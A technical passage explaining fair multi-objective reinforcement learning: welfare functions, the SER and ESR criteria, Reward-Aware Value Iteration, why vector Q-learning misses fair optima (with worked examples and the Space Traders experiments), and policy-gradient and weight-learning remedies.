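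Finding the exact optimum is hard under max-min, Gini and Nash welfare, even with two people who agree on the value of every item. An equal split is optimal under all three whenever one exists, so a method that finds the optimum would also solve the number-splitting problem that makes deterministic policies hard to compute under SER. In that problem, a policy that always served whoever had less missed the equal split, so the agent has to plan ahead as well as act on accrued rewards.

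SER with randomisation avoids the difficulty. If the agent gives item j to person i with probability xᵢⱼ, that person's expected total is Σⱼ uᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, the same as if they owned a fraction xᵢⱼ of each item. So the problem becomes one of allocating divisible goods, which the convex program for Nash welfare solves efficiently.

SER can also be learned at the same rate as an ordinary objective. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly shift a policy's action probabilities in the direction that most improves the objective. For a welfare function, that direction depends on everyone's true average return. Because the function is non-linear, using noisy estimates produces a systematic error. The paper reduces this error with an estimator that has the low bias of a very large sample but needs few samples on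 average. An agent can then come within ε of the best SER using on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is also the best rate for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Reward-Aware Value Iteration

The hardness theorem allows the number of people to grow. When there are only a few people, Peng and colleagues can approximate the optimal ESR with an algorithm called Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI). It solves the extended Bellman equation backwards, as we did for the taxi, but rounds each person's accrued reward down to a multiple of a chosen number α after every step. In the example with 30 steps, α = 0.1 leaves at most 96 values per person, so there are at most 96² = 9,216 combinations instead of more than a billion.

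Rounding loses less than α per person per step, so after T steps the n accrued rewards are too low by less than nTα in total. Let δ be small enough that changing people's returns by less than δ in total changes welfare by less than ε. Setting α = δ/(nT) then guarantees a policy whose ESR is within ε of the optimum. Rounding down is also safer than rounding up, because people always have at least the rounded amounts.

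For each number of steps left, the work is of order

|S|²|A|(T/α)ⁿ = |S|²|A|(nT²/δ)ⁿ,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is polynomial in everything except the number of people, which appears in the exponent. Peng and colleagues work through the welfare function Σᵢ ln(xᵢ + 1), for which they set δ = ε/n. With two people, 100 steps and ε = 1, α is 0.0025. Each person then has 40,000 possible values, and each state has 1.6 billion combinations. With five people, α falls to 0.0004 and there are about 10²⁷ combinations.

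The logarithm has 1 added inside it because Nash welfare itself is so steep near zero that guaranteeing a small error would require an extremely fine grid. The same steepness excluded Nash welfare from the guarantee of Cousins and colleagues.

In practice, much coarser grids can work. In taxi tests with γ = 0.999, Peng and colleagues often found better policies than the competing methods with α between 0.4 and 1.2, hundreds of times the value that the guarantee requires. But a grid can also be too coarse. Without discounting, the Nash score for two people fell from 7.56 at α = 1 to 7.08 at α = 1.5, and then to 0 at α = 2. At that point a single trip's reward of 1 disappears in the rounding, so the accrued reward never grows. (Strictly rounding down would lose it at 1.5 as well, so the code probably rounds to the nearest multiple.)

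The calculation also suits parallel hardware, because all entries with the same number of steps left can be computed independently. Peng and colleagues report that a graphics processor ran it about 560 times faster than a 16-core desktop processor.

RAVI requires the transition probabilities as input. For an unknown environment, Peng and colleagues add an exploration scheme similar to E4, the learner of Cousins and colleagues, but it runs RAVI on the known states and stops once the resulting policy is good enough. With high probability, it finds a near-optimal policy after a number of actions that is exponential only in the number of people. However, the stopping rule requires the optimal ESR, which a designer would rarely know, and the experiments test only the planning part.

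### Results in the taxi environment

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI in the taxi environment of Fan and colleagues, using a 15 × 15 grid and two to five queues of passengers, with each queue counted as one person. Episodes lasted 100 steps without discounting, and α was 1. The competitors included Welfare Q-learning, which adds accrued rewards to its learned estimates when it chooses an action, and a model-based mixture, which computes the best policy for each queue and follows each policy for an equal share of the episode. This mixture switches policies within an episode, unlike those in earlier sections. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

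| People | Welfare function | RAVI | Model-based mixture | Welfare Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nash | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 |
| 3 | Nash | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
| 4 | Nash | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 5 | Nash | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 2 | Max-min | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0.39 |
| 3 | Max-min | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Max-min | 1.70 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | Max-min | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

A learner with equal fixed weights scores 0 in all eight cases. RAVI has the highest Nash score for every number of people, and with five people its score is nearly twice that of Welfare Q-learning. The mixture does well with two people, who get 50 steps each. With five, each queue gets only 20 steps, apparently too few to complete a trip for at least one queue, so the mixture scores 0 on both welfare functions.

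RAVI's max-min score for two people is surprisingly low, at 3.00 compared with 4.07 for the mixture. A version of the mixture that learns its policies by Q-learning also scores higher than RAVI for two people, with 3.48, and slightly higher for three, with 2.03. These results shouldn't be possible, because the rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, so a grid with α = 1 loses no information and RAVI should find the exact optimum.

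The same results include a better policy. Peng and colleagues also ran RAVI with a generalised mean, ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), which approaches max-min welfare as p becomes very negative. With p = −10 and two people, the score was 5.279 in all ten runs. Returns of 5 and 6 trips give this score, so the worse-off person got 5 trips, more than under either method in the max-min test. For three people, the score of 3.115 corresponds to returns of 3, 3 and 4, so the minimum was 3, while the max-min run reached only 2. The max-min runs therefore missed the optimum, but not because of a flaw in the theory behind the algorithm.

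The running times Peng and colleagues report suggest a possible cause. With the same grid, the table is the same size for every welfare function, so the runs should take about equally long. But with five people, RAVI took 0.04 hours for p = −10 and 118.63 hours for p = 0.9. The runs may have used tables of different sizes, perhaps to save memory, which Peng and colleagues say is the main reason they kept their environments small. If a table covered only up to three trips per person, RAVI would treat a fourth trip as worthless, and the taxi could end with a score of exactly 3 every time, as it did. This is a guess, and hardware differences might explain some of the gap.

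The experiments also do not test stochastic environments, where accrued rewards matter most. Peng and colleagues leave those tests to future work. Transitions and rewards in the taxi environment are deterministic, so the best policy is a fixed schedule that a taxi with a clock could follow without keeping track of anyone's trips. RAVI's advantage there comes from finding a good schedule. If passengers appeared at random, no fixed schedule could correct the chance imbalances in each shift, and the taxi would have to react to the trips that each neighbourhood had already received.

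## Why standard Q-learning misses the fair optimum

RAVI needs the transition probabilities in advance, but most reinforcement learning agents have to learn from experience. Many of them use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action, and sometimes tries another one to explore. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it moves its estimate towards

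r + γQ(s′, a*), where a* is the greedy action in s′.

This update, called a backup, passes information from later states to earlier ones. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves each time.

The obvious way to extend Q-learning to several people is to store a vector of estimates, one per person, and treat the action with the highest welfare W(Q(s, a)) as greedy. This works as well as ordinary Q-learning when W is a fixed weighted sum, but when W is a fair welfare function, the learner can settle on the wrong policy even if all its estimates are exact.

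### Backups that ignore the past

Suppose an agent receives (4, 0) and must then choose between (0, 4) and (2, 2), without discounting. The scores are for max-min, Nash and Gini welfare, in that order.

| Choice | Score of the choice alone | Total | Score of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0, 0, 1.33 | (4, 4) | 4, 4, 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 2 | (6, 2) | 2, 3.46, 3.33 |

Under all three functions, (2, 2) is better if we count only rewards from the second state onward, but (0, 4) is better if we count rewards from the start. The learner compares only future rewards, so it takes (2, 2) and ends with a total of (6, 2). The example is deterministic, so the failure is the same under SER and ESR.

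The backup then passes the mistake to the start, giving the first action the value (6, 2) instead of (4, 4). If another first action led to a guaranteed total of (3.5, 3.5), the learner would prefer it under all three functions and would stop visiting the state from which it could have reached (4, 4).

Taking (2, 2) would be correct in an episode that began in the second state. The optimum depends on where the episode starts, as it did when one person had a head start. Siddique and colleagues give an example with three states and Gini weights of 5/9 and 4/9. If the agent starts in the first state, the best policy takes the action "Up" in both the first and second states, but if it starts in the second state, "Down" is better in that state. The best choice in our example also changes with the starting state under these weights. In an episode that starts in the second state, (2, 2) beats (0,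 4) by 2 to 1.78, but in one that starts in the first state, a total of (4, 4) beats (6, 2) by 4 to 3.78.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. An agent that reconsiders its plan partway through has a reason to abandon it, like Epstein and Segal's planner, who wanted to compensate the loser after the coin flip. Q-learning re-optimizes in every state. It relies on the Bellman principle that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal for an agent starting from the state it has reached, and that principle fails here.

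Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, show the same failure in a learning experiment. An agent steers a submarine across a grid towards one of several treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. The goal is to get the most valuable treasure that can be reached within 16 steps, which is worth 50 and takes 14 steps. They ran two learners 20 times each, for 10,000 episodes per run. The learner that took account of the time already used found this treasure, while the one that ignored the time used did very badly.

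After 13 steps, the submarine can be directly above the treasure worth 50, with another worth 124 six steps away. Six is less than the time limit of 16, so the learner that ignores the past heads for the larger treasure and arrives after a total of 19 steps. It then learns through its backups that this route breaks the time limit, so it settles for one of the small treasures near the start.

Welfare Q-learning avoids this particular failure by adding the accrued reward c before it applies the welfare function. After t steps, the agent chooses the action with the highest

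W(c + γᵗQ(s, a)).

In the first example, it would then compare (4, 4) with (6, 2) and choose correctly. Vamplew and Foale point out that a value-based learner may need c for this comparison even in a deterministic environment, where the values themselves may not depend on c.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the values generally have to depend on the time step too, and that earlier descriptions of multi-objective Q-learning overlooked this. Suppose γ = 0.5, the accrued reward is (2, 0), and the agent can choose a reward of (6, 6) or (0, 8). If it chooses after one step, the totals are (5, 3) and (2, 4), so (6, 6) is better under max-min welfare. If it chooses after two steps, the totals are (3.5, 1.5) and (2, 2), so (0, 8) is better.

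### Greedy choices cannot mix

Now suppose an episode has a single choice, between (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the designer wants the highest max-min SER. Taking the first action with probability p gives an average of (4p, 1 − p). The best p is 0.2, which gives both people an average of 0.8. But each action alone has a max-min score of 0, so the two tie under the greedy rule. Always taking the same one scores 0. Breaking the tie with a fair coin gives an average of (2, 0.5) and a score of 0.5.

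Replacing max-min with the right weighted sum doesn't help. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the first action is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the second is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so every mix of the two is also worth 0.8. The max-min optimal mix therefore maximises the weighted sum, but the right probability can't be determined from the values because every other mix ties with it.

A tie like this is unavoidable when a mix maximises the weighted sum, because the weighted value of a mix is the average of its actions' values. If one of these actions were worth more than another, always taking it would beat the mix. Slightly different weights break the tie but give a worse result. With weights of 0.21 and 0.79, the first action is worth 0.84 and the second 0.79, so the learner always takes the first and has a max-min score of 0.

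Kim and colleagues explain that under SER, an action's contribution depends on the policy's overall average return, so the learner can't evaluate actions one at a time and has to optimise their probabilities jointly. Returns of (9, 1) and (1, 9), which fit their three-action example, are both worth 5 with equal weights, but a mix of them can score anywhere from log 9 to log 25, depending on the probabilities.

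How much the greedy rule loses depends on the welfare function. If two actions give (4, 0) and (0, 1), the greedy rule finds the optimum under the Gini function, which is to always take the first action, for a score of 1.33. Under Nash welfare, both actions score 0 and the best mix is 50:50, so a learner that breaks ties with a fair coin happens to choose the optimal mix.

#### Why exploration noise is no remedy

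The random actions Q-learners take while exploring don't generally provide the missing mix. A common method is to take a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the non-greedy one 5% of the time. In the max-min example, it scores 0.05 if the first action is greedy and 0.2 if the second is.

If the second action is greedy and ε = 0.4, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.2, which happens to be the optimal mix. But the designer would have to know that mix to choose this ε, and the same ε would apply in every other state, including states where a random action does harm. Designers also usually reduce ε towards zero by the end of training.

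Another common method, softmax exploration, gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values. Since the two actions have equal values here, it gives them equal probabilities and scores 0.5, however the designer tunes it.

The backups also don't account for the mix of actions that exploration produces, because they use the value of acting greedily from the next state on. Q-learning therefore doesn't evaluate the random policy that the agent is following.

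### Averaging at the wrong point

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learner that uses a neural network to produce its estimates. Siddique and colleagues adapted it to the Gini function by making the network predict a vector. In the backup, their version selects the next action by

a* = the action a′ with the highest W(r + γQ(s′, a′)).

When transitions are random, this formula applies the Gini function separately to each possible next state s′. SER would require averaging over those states first, which Siddique and colleagues say is hard to compute. They conclude that their algorithm maximises the expected Gini score instead of the Gini score of the expectation. By Jensen's inequality, the expected Gini score is a lower bound on the objective they wanted.

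Maximising a lower bound can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent starts in state X or state Y with equal probability. In X it can choose (10, 0) or (4, 4), and in Y it can choose (0, 10) or (4, 4). The last column lists max-min, Nash and Gini scores.

| Choice in X | Choice in Y | Average return | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4, 4, 4 |
| (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (7, 2) | 2, 3.74, 3.67 |
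| (4, 4) | (0, 10) | (2, 7) | 2, 3.74, 3.67 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 5 |

The learner takes (4, 4) in both states, because (4, 4) has the higher welfare in each state on its own. The best policy takes the lopsided action in both. This policy is deterministic and stationary, so a Q-learner could carry it out. Knowing the accrued reward doesn't help, since nobody has received any reward before the choice. Even a learner that knew the exact SER of every policy could get stuck if it changed its action in one state at a time, because either change alone lowers the SER.

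The algorithm does not optimise ESR in general, although its choice of (4, 4) in both states is optimal under ESR. Its estimates are averages of vectors, so it makes the opposite error when the randomness comes after the choice. Suppose one action leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability and another always gives (4, 4). The learner stores (5, 5) for the first action and chooses it. This is optimal under SER but not under ESR, where the lottery scores only 0, 0 and 3.33.

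Vector Q-learning thus averages over chance events after a decision but not before it, and in general it maximises neither criterion. The lower-bound argument applies only to how the backup selects a*, not to the whole algorithm.

The formula for a* includes the latest reward r, so the backup accounts for one step of history. In the example that begins with (4, 0), the backup would select (0, 4) and correctly value the first action at (4, 4). However, an agent that then acted on the second state's estimates alone would still take (2, 2), and the backup would not account for any rewards received before r.

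Siddique and colleagues tested the Gini version of DQN on two tasks, with 50 runs each: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, with weights equivalent to 2/3 and 1/3, and controlling traffic lights for four roads. It had a higher Gini score than ordinary DQN on both. It did well on the conservation task, but on the traffic task the best score came from a Gini version of PPO, which learns action probabilities directly. Siddique and colleagues suggest that the traffic task may call for a stochastic policy. But methods that learn action probabilities often beat DQN on the plain average as well, so part of the gap may be unrelated to fairness.

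#### Value function interference

Vamplew and colleagues use "value function interference" to mean errors that arise when a learner averages the vectors of different outcomes. They tested it with three objectives and a utility equal to twice the first component minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chance, both of which have a utility of 9. Another always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. The first action is better under ESR, but its average vector is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so the learner should end up choosing the second.

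Each combination of learning rate and exploration level was tested in 100 trials of 500 episodes. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Very high learning rates often worked because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome, so it never settles at the average. Such rates are unlikely to work in more complex random environments.

Interference also occurs in deterministic environments. In a second test, the agent first chooses between states B and C. In B, one action gives (7, −1, −5) and the other (7, −5, −1). In C, the better action gives (8, −3, −3). The agent should go to B, where both actions have a utility of 9. But if it breaks the tie in B at random, the value of going to B drifts towards the average, (7, −3, −3), and the agent goes to C instead.

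Always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered action reduced the number of wrong outcomes by 1,493, or almost 30% of all trials. Favouring the higher-numbered action reduced it by 1,385, so the benefit came mostly from removing the randomness rather than from the direction of the bias. Many trials still failed, probably because the greedy action in B kept changing while the estimates settled. When Vamplew and colleagues broke the tie by lowering one reward by 0.0001, almost all trials succeeded. Neural networks may make interference worse, since their greedy actions change very often during training.

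Fair welfare functions are prone to such ties because impartiality gives mirror-image outcomes the same score. However, their concavity reverses the error. Suppose B offers a choice between (6, 2) and (2, 6), and C offers a sure (3.5, 3.5). Both actions in B score 2 under max-min welfare, 3.46 under Nash and 3.33 under Gini. Random tie-breaking gives B a value of (4, 4), which scores 4 under all three, so the agent chooses B over C. Under ESR this is a mistake, because every episode through B ends at (6, 2) or (2, 6), and both score less than C's 3.5.

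Under SER, going to B is the right choice only if the agent keeps breaking the tie at random after training. If the designer fixes the choice at deployment, the average becomes (6, 2) or (2, 6), and going to C would have been better. Using the fixed rule during training avoids this mismatch, but the learner then goes to C and never finds the fair mix in B. Deterministic tie-breaking is a sensible precaution for ESR or when the final policy must be deterministic, but not for SER in general.

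### The Space Traders experiments

The example with X and Y shows that a Q-learner can miss the SER optimum even when the optimum is deterministic. Vamplew and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with Space Traders, the delivery problem we used earlier. A ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can take an indirect route that is always safe, take a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or teleport instantly with an 85% chance of success. The goal is to minimise average time while completing at least 88% of missions.

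The table shows the success rate and average time for all nine deterministic policies.

| Outward leg | Indirect return | Direct return | Teleport return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12 |
| Direct | 90%, 14.5 | 81%, 12.61 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.72 | 72.25%, 0 |

Only three policies reach an 88% success rate, and the fastest goes out directly and returns indirectly. A Q-learner tends to go out indirectly and return directly, which has the same success rate but takes 5.4 units longer.

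The error begins at planet B. The reward for success comes only at the end, so the accrued success at B is zero whichever route the ship took there. From B, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the 88% target, and takes 7.9 units on average, compared with 10 for the indirect route. The learner therefore always chooses the direct return. With a direct return, the overall success rate stays above 88% only if the ship takes the indirect route out.

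At B, the learner has no information about missions that failed before getting there. If the ship goes out directly, 10% of missions have already failed, so the return has to be safe. If it goes out indirectly, none have failed and the return can be riskier. Adding the accrued reward to the state doesn't provide this information, because that reward describes only the current episode.

#### Attempts to repair the learner

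*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tests three remedies, with 20 trials of 20,000 episodes per setting. It also compares a constant learning rate with one that shrinks to zero, which makes the estimates less noisy late in training. The table shows how many trials ended with the best policy.

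| Method | Constant learning rate | Shrinking learning rate | Shrinking rate, modified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Statistics from other episodes | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Commitment to a whole policy | 14 | 20 | Nearly all |

With a constant learning rate, the standard learner ended with the slower 90% policy in 13 of 20 trials and with other wrong policies in six. With a shrinking rate, it ended with that policy in all 20. The shrinking rate removed the noise, but the learner still failed every time, so noise was not the main cause.

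The first remedy gives a reward of −1 whenever a mission fails. With rewards ranging from −1 to 1, the 88% target becomes an average of 0.76. A direct outward leg has an average success reward of −0.1, which is included in the accrued reward at B. A direct return would bring the total to −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which is too low, so the learner returns indirectly. But this only works if the penalty arrives by the time the learner reaches B. When Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state that delayed the failure, the accrued reward at B was zero again and the learner went back to the slower policy.

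The second remedy, Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS), estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what happens in the episodes that don't reach it. It includes those episodes in the average before choosing an action. MOSS solved the original task but failed in every trial when Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs. After the swap, the best policy is to go out indirectly and return directly.

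This happens because MOSS collects its statistics from all training episodes, including exploratory ones that fail on the way out. If the ship reached B in 95% of training episodes, a direct return would seem to succeed only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, although the true figure after an indirect outward leg is 90%. MOSS's success on the original task was therefore partly luck, because that task suited its bias towards safe returns.

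In the third remedy, the agent chooses one of the nine policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, instead of deciding separately in each state. It therefore only has to estimate nine average returns. The journal version, *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025), reports that this approach found the best policy in all but one trial across all variants when the learning rate shrank. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions per state, there are 9 policies for two states, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

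#### How much noise matters

The approach that commits to a whole policy makes no local decisions, so its six failures with a constant learning rate must come from noise. At the learning rate of 0.01 used in these experiments, the estimated success rate of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, because each new success or failure shifts the estimate. This is as large as the margin between 90% and the 88% target, so the best policy regularly appears to miss the target. In one run, a lucky series of missions raised the estimate above 88% for the policy that takes the direct route both ways, although its true success rate is 81%.

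Noise should do less damage under max-min and Gini welfare, which have no threshold. If every person's estimated return is within ε of the truth, the estimated welfare is also within ε, so choosing the wrong action lowers welfare by at most 2ε. Nash welfare doesn't have this guarantee because it is steep near zero.

Q-learners also tend to overestimate returns. Vamplew and colleagues simulated this by adding the same amount to every component of every action's value. This didn't change the choices of a learner with a weighted sum, but a learner with a threshold function made many wrong choices even when the overestimate was small. Max-min and Gini welfare would also give the same choices, since adding δ to everyone's return adds δ to every score. Nash welfare can give different ones. It ranks (3.1, 3.1) above (9, 1), by 3.1 to 3, but if we add 1 to every return, it ranks (10, 2) above (4.1,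 4.1), by 4.47 to 4.1. Overestimates that differ between actions can mislead a learner with any of these functions.

#### How far the problem extends

Such learners also fail outside Space Traders, which is a tiny task with a threshold in place of a welfare function. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) found failures in a common type of control task, in which the agent's top priority is to reach a goal and the other objectives measure the quality of its route. They also attribute the problem to the failure of the Bellman equation. The example with X and Y shows that local decisions can miss the optimum under all three fair welfare functions.

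Ding and colleagues limit their conclusion to learners that optimize SER with a non-linear function in a stochastic environment. They suggest that the problem may have gone unnoticed because benchmarks contained little randomness. Three of the four environments in the first widely used benchmark set were fully deterministic.

They also discuss K-learning, a partial fix that Vincent proposed in 2024. Its values depend on the whole sequence of states and actions so far, and it finds the best policy for SER in most runs on these small tasks. However, its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states, so it has much the same scaling problem as listing every policy.

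Q-learning has better prospects under ESR, because the extended Bellman equation of Peng, Tian and Fain makes local decisions valid again once the state includes the accrued reward and the time left. The learner must then estimate expected welfare, or the whole distribution of returns, instead of an average return vector. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues use methods that learn distributions to build a value-based learner for ESR, and prove that the approach is valid.

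## Choosing a learner that can reach the fair optimum

A learner for SER has to adjust its action probabilities jointly, while a learner for ESR has to react to the rewards already received. Few algorithms can do both, so the designer should decide between SER and ESR before choosing an algorithm.

### Policy gradients for fair averages

Policy-gradient methods suit SER because they store action probabilities directly instead of deriving a greedy action from estimated values. Let V be the policy's value vector, and let uᵢ be the rate at which welfare rises when person i gains a little. By the chain rule, the direction of steepest improvement is

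∇W(V) = u₁∇V₁ + … + uₙ∇Vₙ,

where ∇Vᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for person i's return. Each update is therefore an ordinary update for a weighted sum, but the weights change as the policy changes. Under Gini welfare, uᵢ is the weight for person i's current rank. Under max-min, the worst-off person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0.

In the single choice between (4, 0) and (0, 1), choosing (4, 0) with probability p gives an average of (4p, 1 − p). If p = 0.5, the second person is worse off and loses 1 per unit of p, so a max-min learner lowers p. If p = 0.1, the first person is worse off and gains 4 per unit of p, so the learner raises p. If each update changes p by 0.01 times this slope, p eventually moves between about 0.19 and 0.24. If the steps shrink over time, p settles at the optimum of 0.2.

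Small joint changes also solve the example with states X and Y, where changing the action in one state at a time failed. Let q be the probability of choosing (10, 0) over (4, 4) in X, and q′ the probability of choosing (0, 10) over (4, 4) in Y. The average return is

(4 + 3q − 2q′, 4 − 2q + 3q′).

Raising only one of the probabilities hurts someone, but raising both equally helps both people. When the first person is behind, a max-min update raises q by 3 units and lowers q′ by 2. When the second person is behind, it does the reverse. One update of each kind raises both probabilities by 1 unit, which leads towards the optimum of (5, 5).

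In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues applied the Gini version of this gradient to PPO and to A2C, a simpler algorithm of the same kind. Both algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict returns. In the fair versions, the critic predicts a separate return for each person, and the learner averages these predictions over starting states to see who is worse off. The policy doesn't need a record of past rewards, because a stationary stochastic policy is enough for SER.

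As we saw, Gini-PPO beat the Gini version of DQN on the traffic task. A third task, run 20 times, was to divide bandwidth among 16 computers in a simulated data centre. The Gini weights halved from each rank to the next, so the worst-off computer counted 32,768 times as much as the best-off one. A standard DQN can't handle this task because the actions are continuous and it has to compare a finite list of actions. Gini-PPO and Gini-A2C both had higher Gini scores than their ordinary versions. These comparisons isolate the effect of the welfare function, unlike the comparison with DQN.

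### Learning the weights along with the policy

Q-learning can also reach the max-min optimum if it learns suitable weights for each person's return and randomises correctly. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that the lowest return equals the smallest weighted average of everyone's returns. Let L(w) be the highest weighted average return that any policy can achieve with weights w. Because the achievable average returns form a convex set, the max-min optimum equals the smallest value of L(w) over all w.

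With a weight of w on the first person and 1 − w on the second, the choice between (4, 0) and (0, 1) gives L(w) = max(4w, 1 − w). This is smallest at w = 0.2, where it equals 0.8, the correct max-min score. But the two actions tie at these weights, as before, so minimizing L gives the best score but not a policy that achieves it. Park and colleagues show the same problem in White's example, where the greedy policies for the optimal weights have a max-min score of 0.

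Their solution is to add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. This turns Q-learning into soft Q-learning, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. For our two actions, the function to minimise becomes

L(w) = τ ln(exp(4w/τ) + exp((1 − w)/τ)).

Its slope is 4p − (1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. The slope is zero when 4p = 1 − p, so p = 0.2. The table shows how the learned weights lead to p = 0.2 when τ = 0.1.

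| Weights on the two people | Weighted values of the actions | Probability of the first action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | almost 1 | (4, 0) |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | (2, 0.5) |
| 0.172, 0.828 | 0.689, 0.828 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.007 | (0.03, 0.99) |

Softmax exploration failed earlier because it used the weights in the second row, where the values tie. Here the learner keeps moving weight to whoever has the lower average return until the returns are equal. The final weights depend on τ, but the probability is exactly 0.2 for any τ up to about 0.72.

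In other problems the bonus causes a small error. In White's example, Park and colleagues find that the two lopsided actions each have probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2τ))). With τ = 0.1, the agent takes the inferior (1, 1) action 0.3% of the time. With τ = 1, it does so 23% of the time, which lowers each person's average from 1.5 to 1.38.

Park and colleagues cover only max-min, but the same idea should work for the Gini function if the learner can choose w only from weighted averages of the reordered Gini weights. For two people and Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, w must stay between 1/3 and 2/3. In our example, L(w) is then smallest at w = 1/3. The first action scores 1.33 there and the second scores 0.67, so the learner always takes the first action, which is the Gini optimum.

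#### How the algorithm updates the weights

The slope of L with respect to a person's weight is that person's average return under the current policy. Park and colleagues estimate these slopes at each update by perturbing the weights at random, briefly training a copy of the Q-network for each perturbation, and fitting a linear function to the resulting values of L. They then move the weights in the direction that lowers L, while keeping them non-negative and adding up to 1. About 20 perturbations were enough in their tests.

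They compared the method with ordinary DQN, trained on the average reward, and with a max-min version of DQN, using five random seeds. In a simulated junction with more traffic from the north and south, the worst-off direction had a return of −1,455 under the method, compared with −2,397 under ordinary DQN and −1,837 under max-min DQN. Returns are negative because they measure waiting. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When the weights were fixed and equal, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again, so learning the weights accounts for much of the improvement.

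The second test, a maze with one item of one type and three of another, is less informative about fairness because an agent can collect all four items, which is best for both objectives. The optimum is therefore the same for the average reward and for every fair welfare function. On average, the new method collected 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, ordinary DQN 0.76 and 2.56, and max-min DQN 0.64 and 0.60. These differences reflect how well each algorithm learned rather than whether it could find a fair compromise. Neither test includes a policy-gradient method, so they don't show which of the two approaches to SER is better.

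### Mixing several learned policies

A designer can also reach a fair average by training several ordinary agents with different fixed weights and picking one at random for each episode. In our example, an agent trained with equal weights always takes (4, 0), and one trained with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 always takes (0, 1). Using the first agent in 20% of episodes and the second in the rest gives an average of (0.8, 0.8).

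The designer can decide which agents to train by reusing the test for whether a policy is optimal. In the version of White's problem where the third action gives (2, 2), suppose the first two agents learn policies that return (3, 0) and (0, 3). Their best mix returns (1.5, 1.5). With equal weights, this mix scores 1.5, but an agent trained on those weights would learn to take the third action and score 2. The designer adds this agent and recomputes the best mix, which now uses only the new agent. Another agent trained with equal weights would not score above 2, so the search can stop.

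The method works with any single-reward algorithm, and the final step is a small optimisation over the agents' average returns. Errors in these averages carry over to the mix. If the designer estimates the first agent's return as (5, 0) instead of (4, 0), equalising the two people's estimated averages gives that agent a probability of 1/6, and the worst-off person's true average falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Drawing one agent per episode makes single episodes very unequal, so the method is unsuitable for ESR.

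### Learning to be fair in every episode

A policy-gradient learner can switch from SER to ESR by changing how it scores episodes. It runs an episode and makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to a score computed from the return G. The score is W(G) for ESR and w · G for SER, where the current average return sets the weights w. In the choice between (4, 0) and (0, 1), W(G) is zero for both actions under max-min, so the ESR learner does not update its policy. The SER learner gives a higher score to the action that benefits the person with the lower average return.

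If the policy depends only on the current state, gradient ascent on the ESR objective searches for the best memoryless policy. When one unit goes to A or B at each of ten steps, that policy flips a fair coin every time and has a max-min ESR of 3.77. If the state also includes the accrued reward c and the time left, actor-critic methods such as PPO and A2C can search for the full optimum. Q-learning can too if the actions are discrete.

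The obvious reward for such a learner is the episode's welfare, paid at the end. In their work on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues spread it over the episode by rewarding each step with the change in welfare:

W(c + γᵗr) − W(c).

The changes add up to W(G) − W(0), so this reward has the same optimal policy. In the example where an agent receives (4, 0) and then chooses between (0, 4) and (2, 2), the first step earns a reward of 1.33 under the Gini function. Choosing (0, 4) then adds 2.67 and choosing (2, 2) adds 2, so the reward correctly favors (0, 4). The learner must not discount these changes again, because the accrued reward is already discounted.

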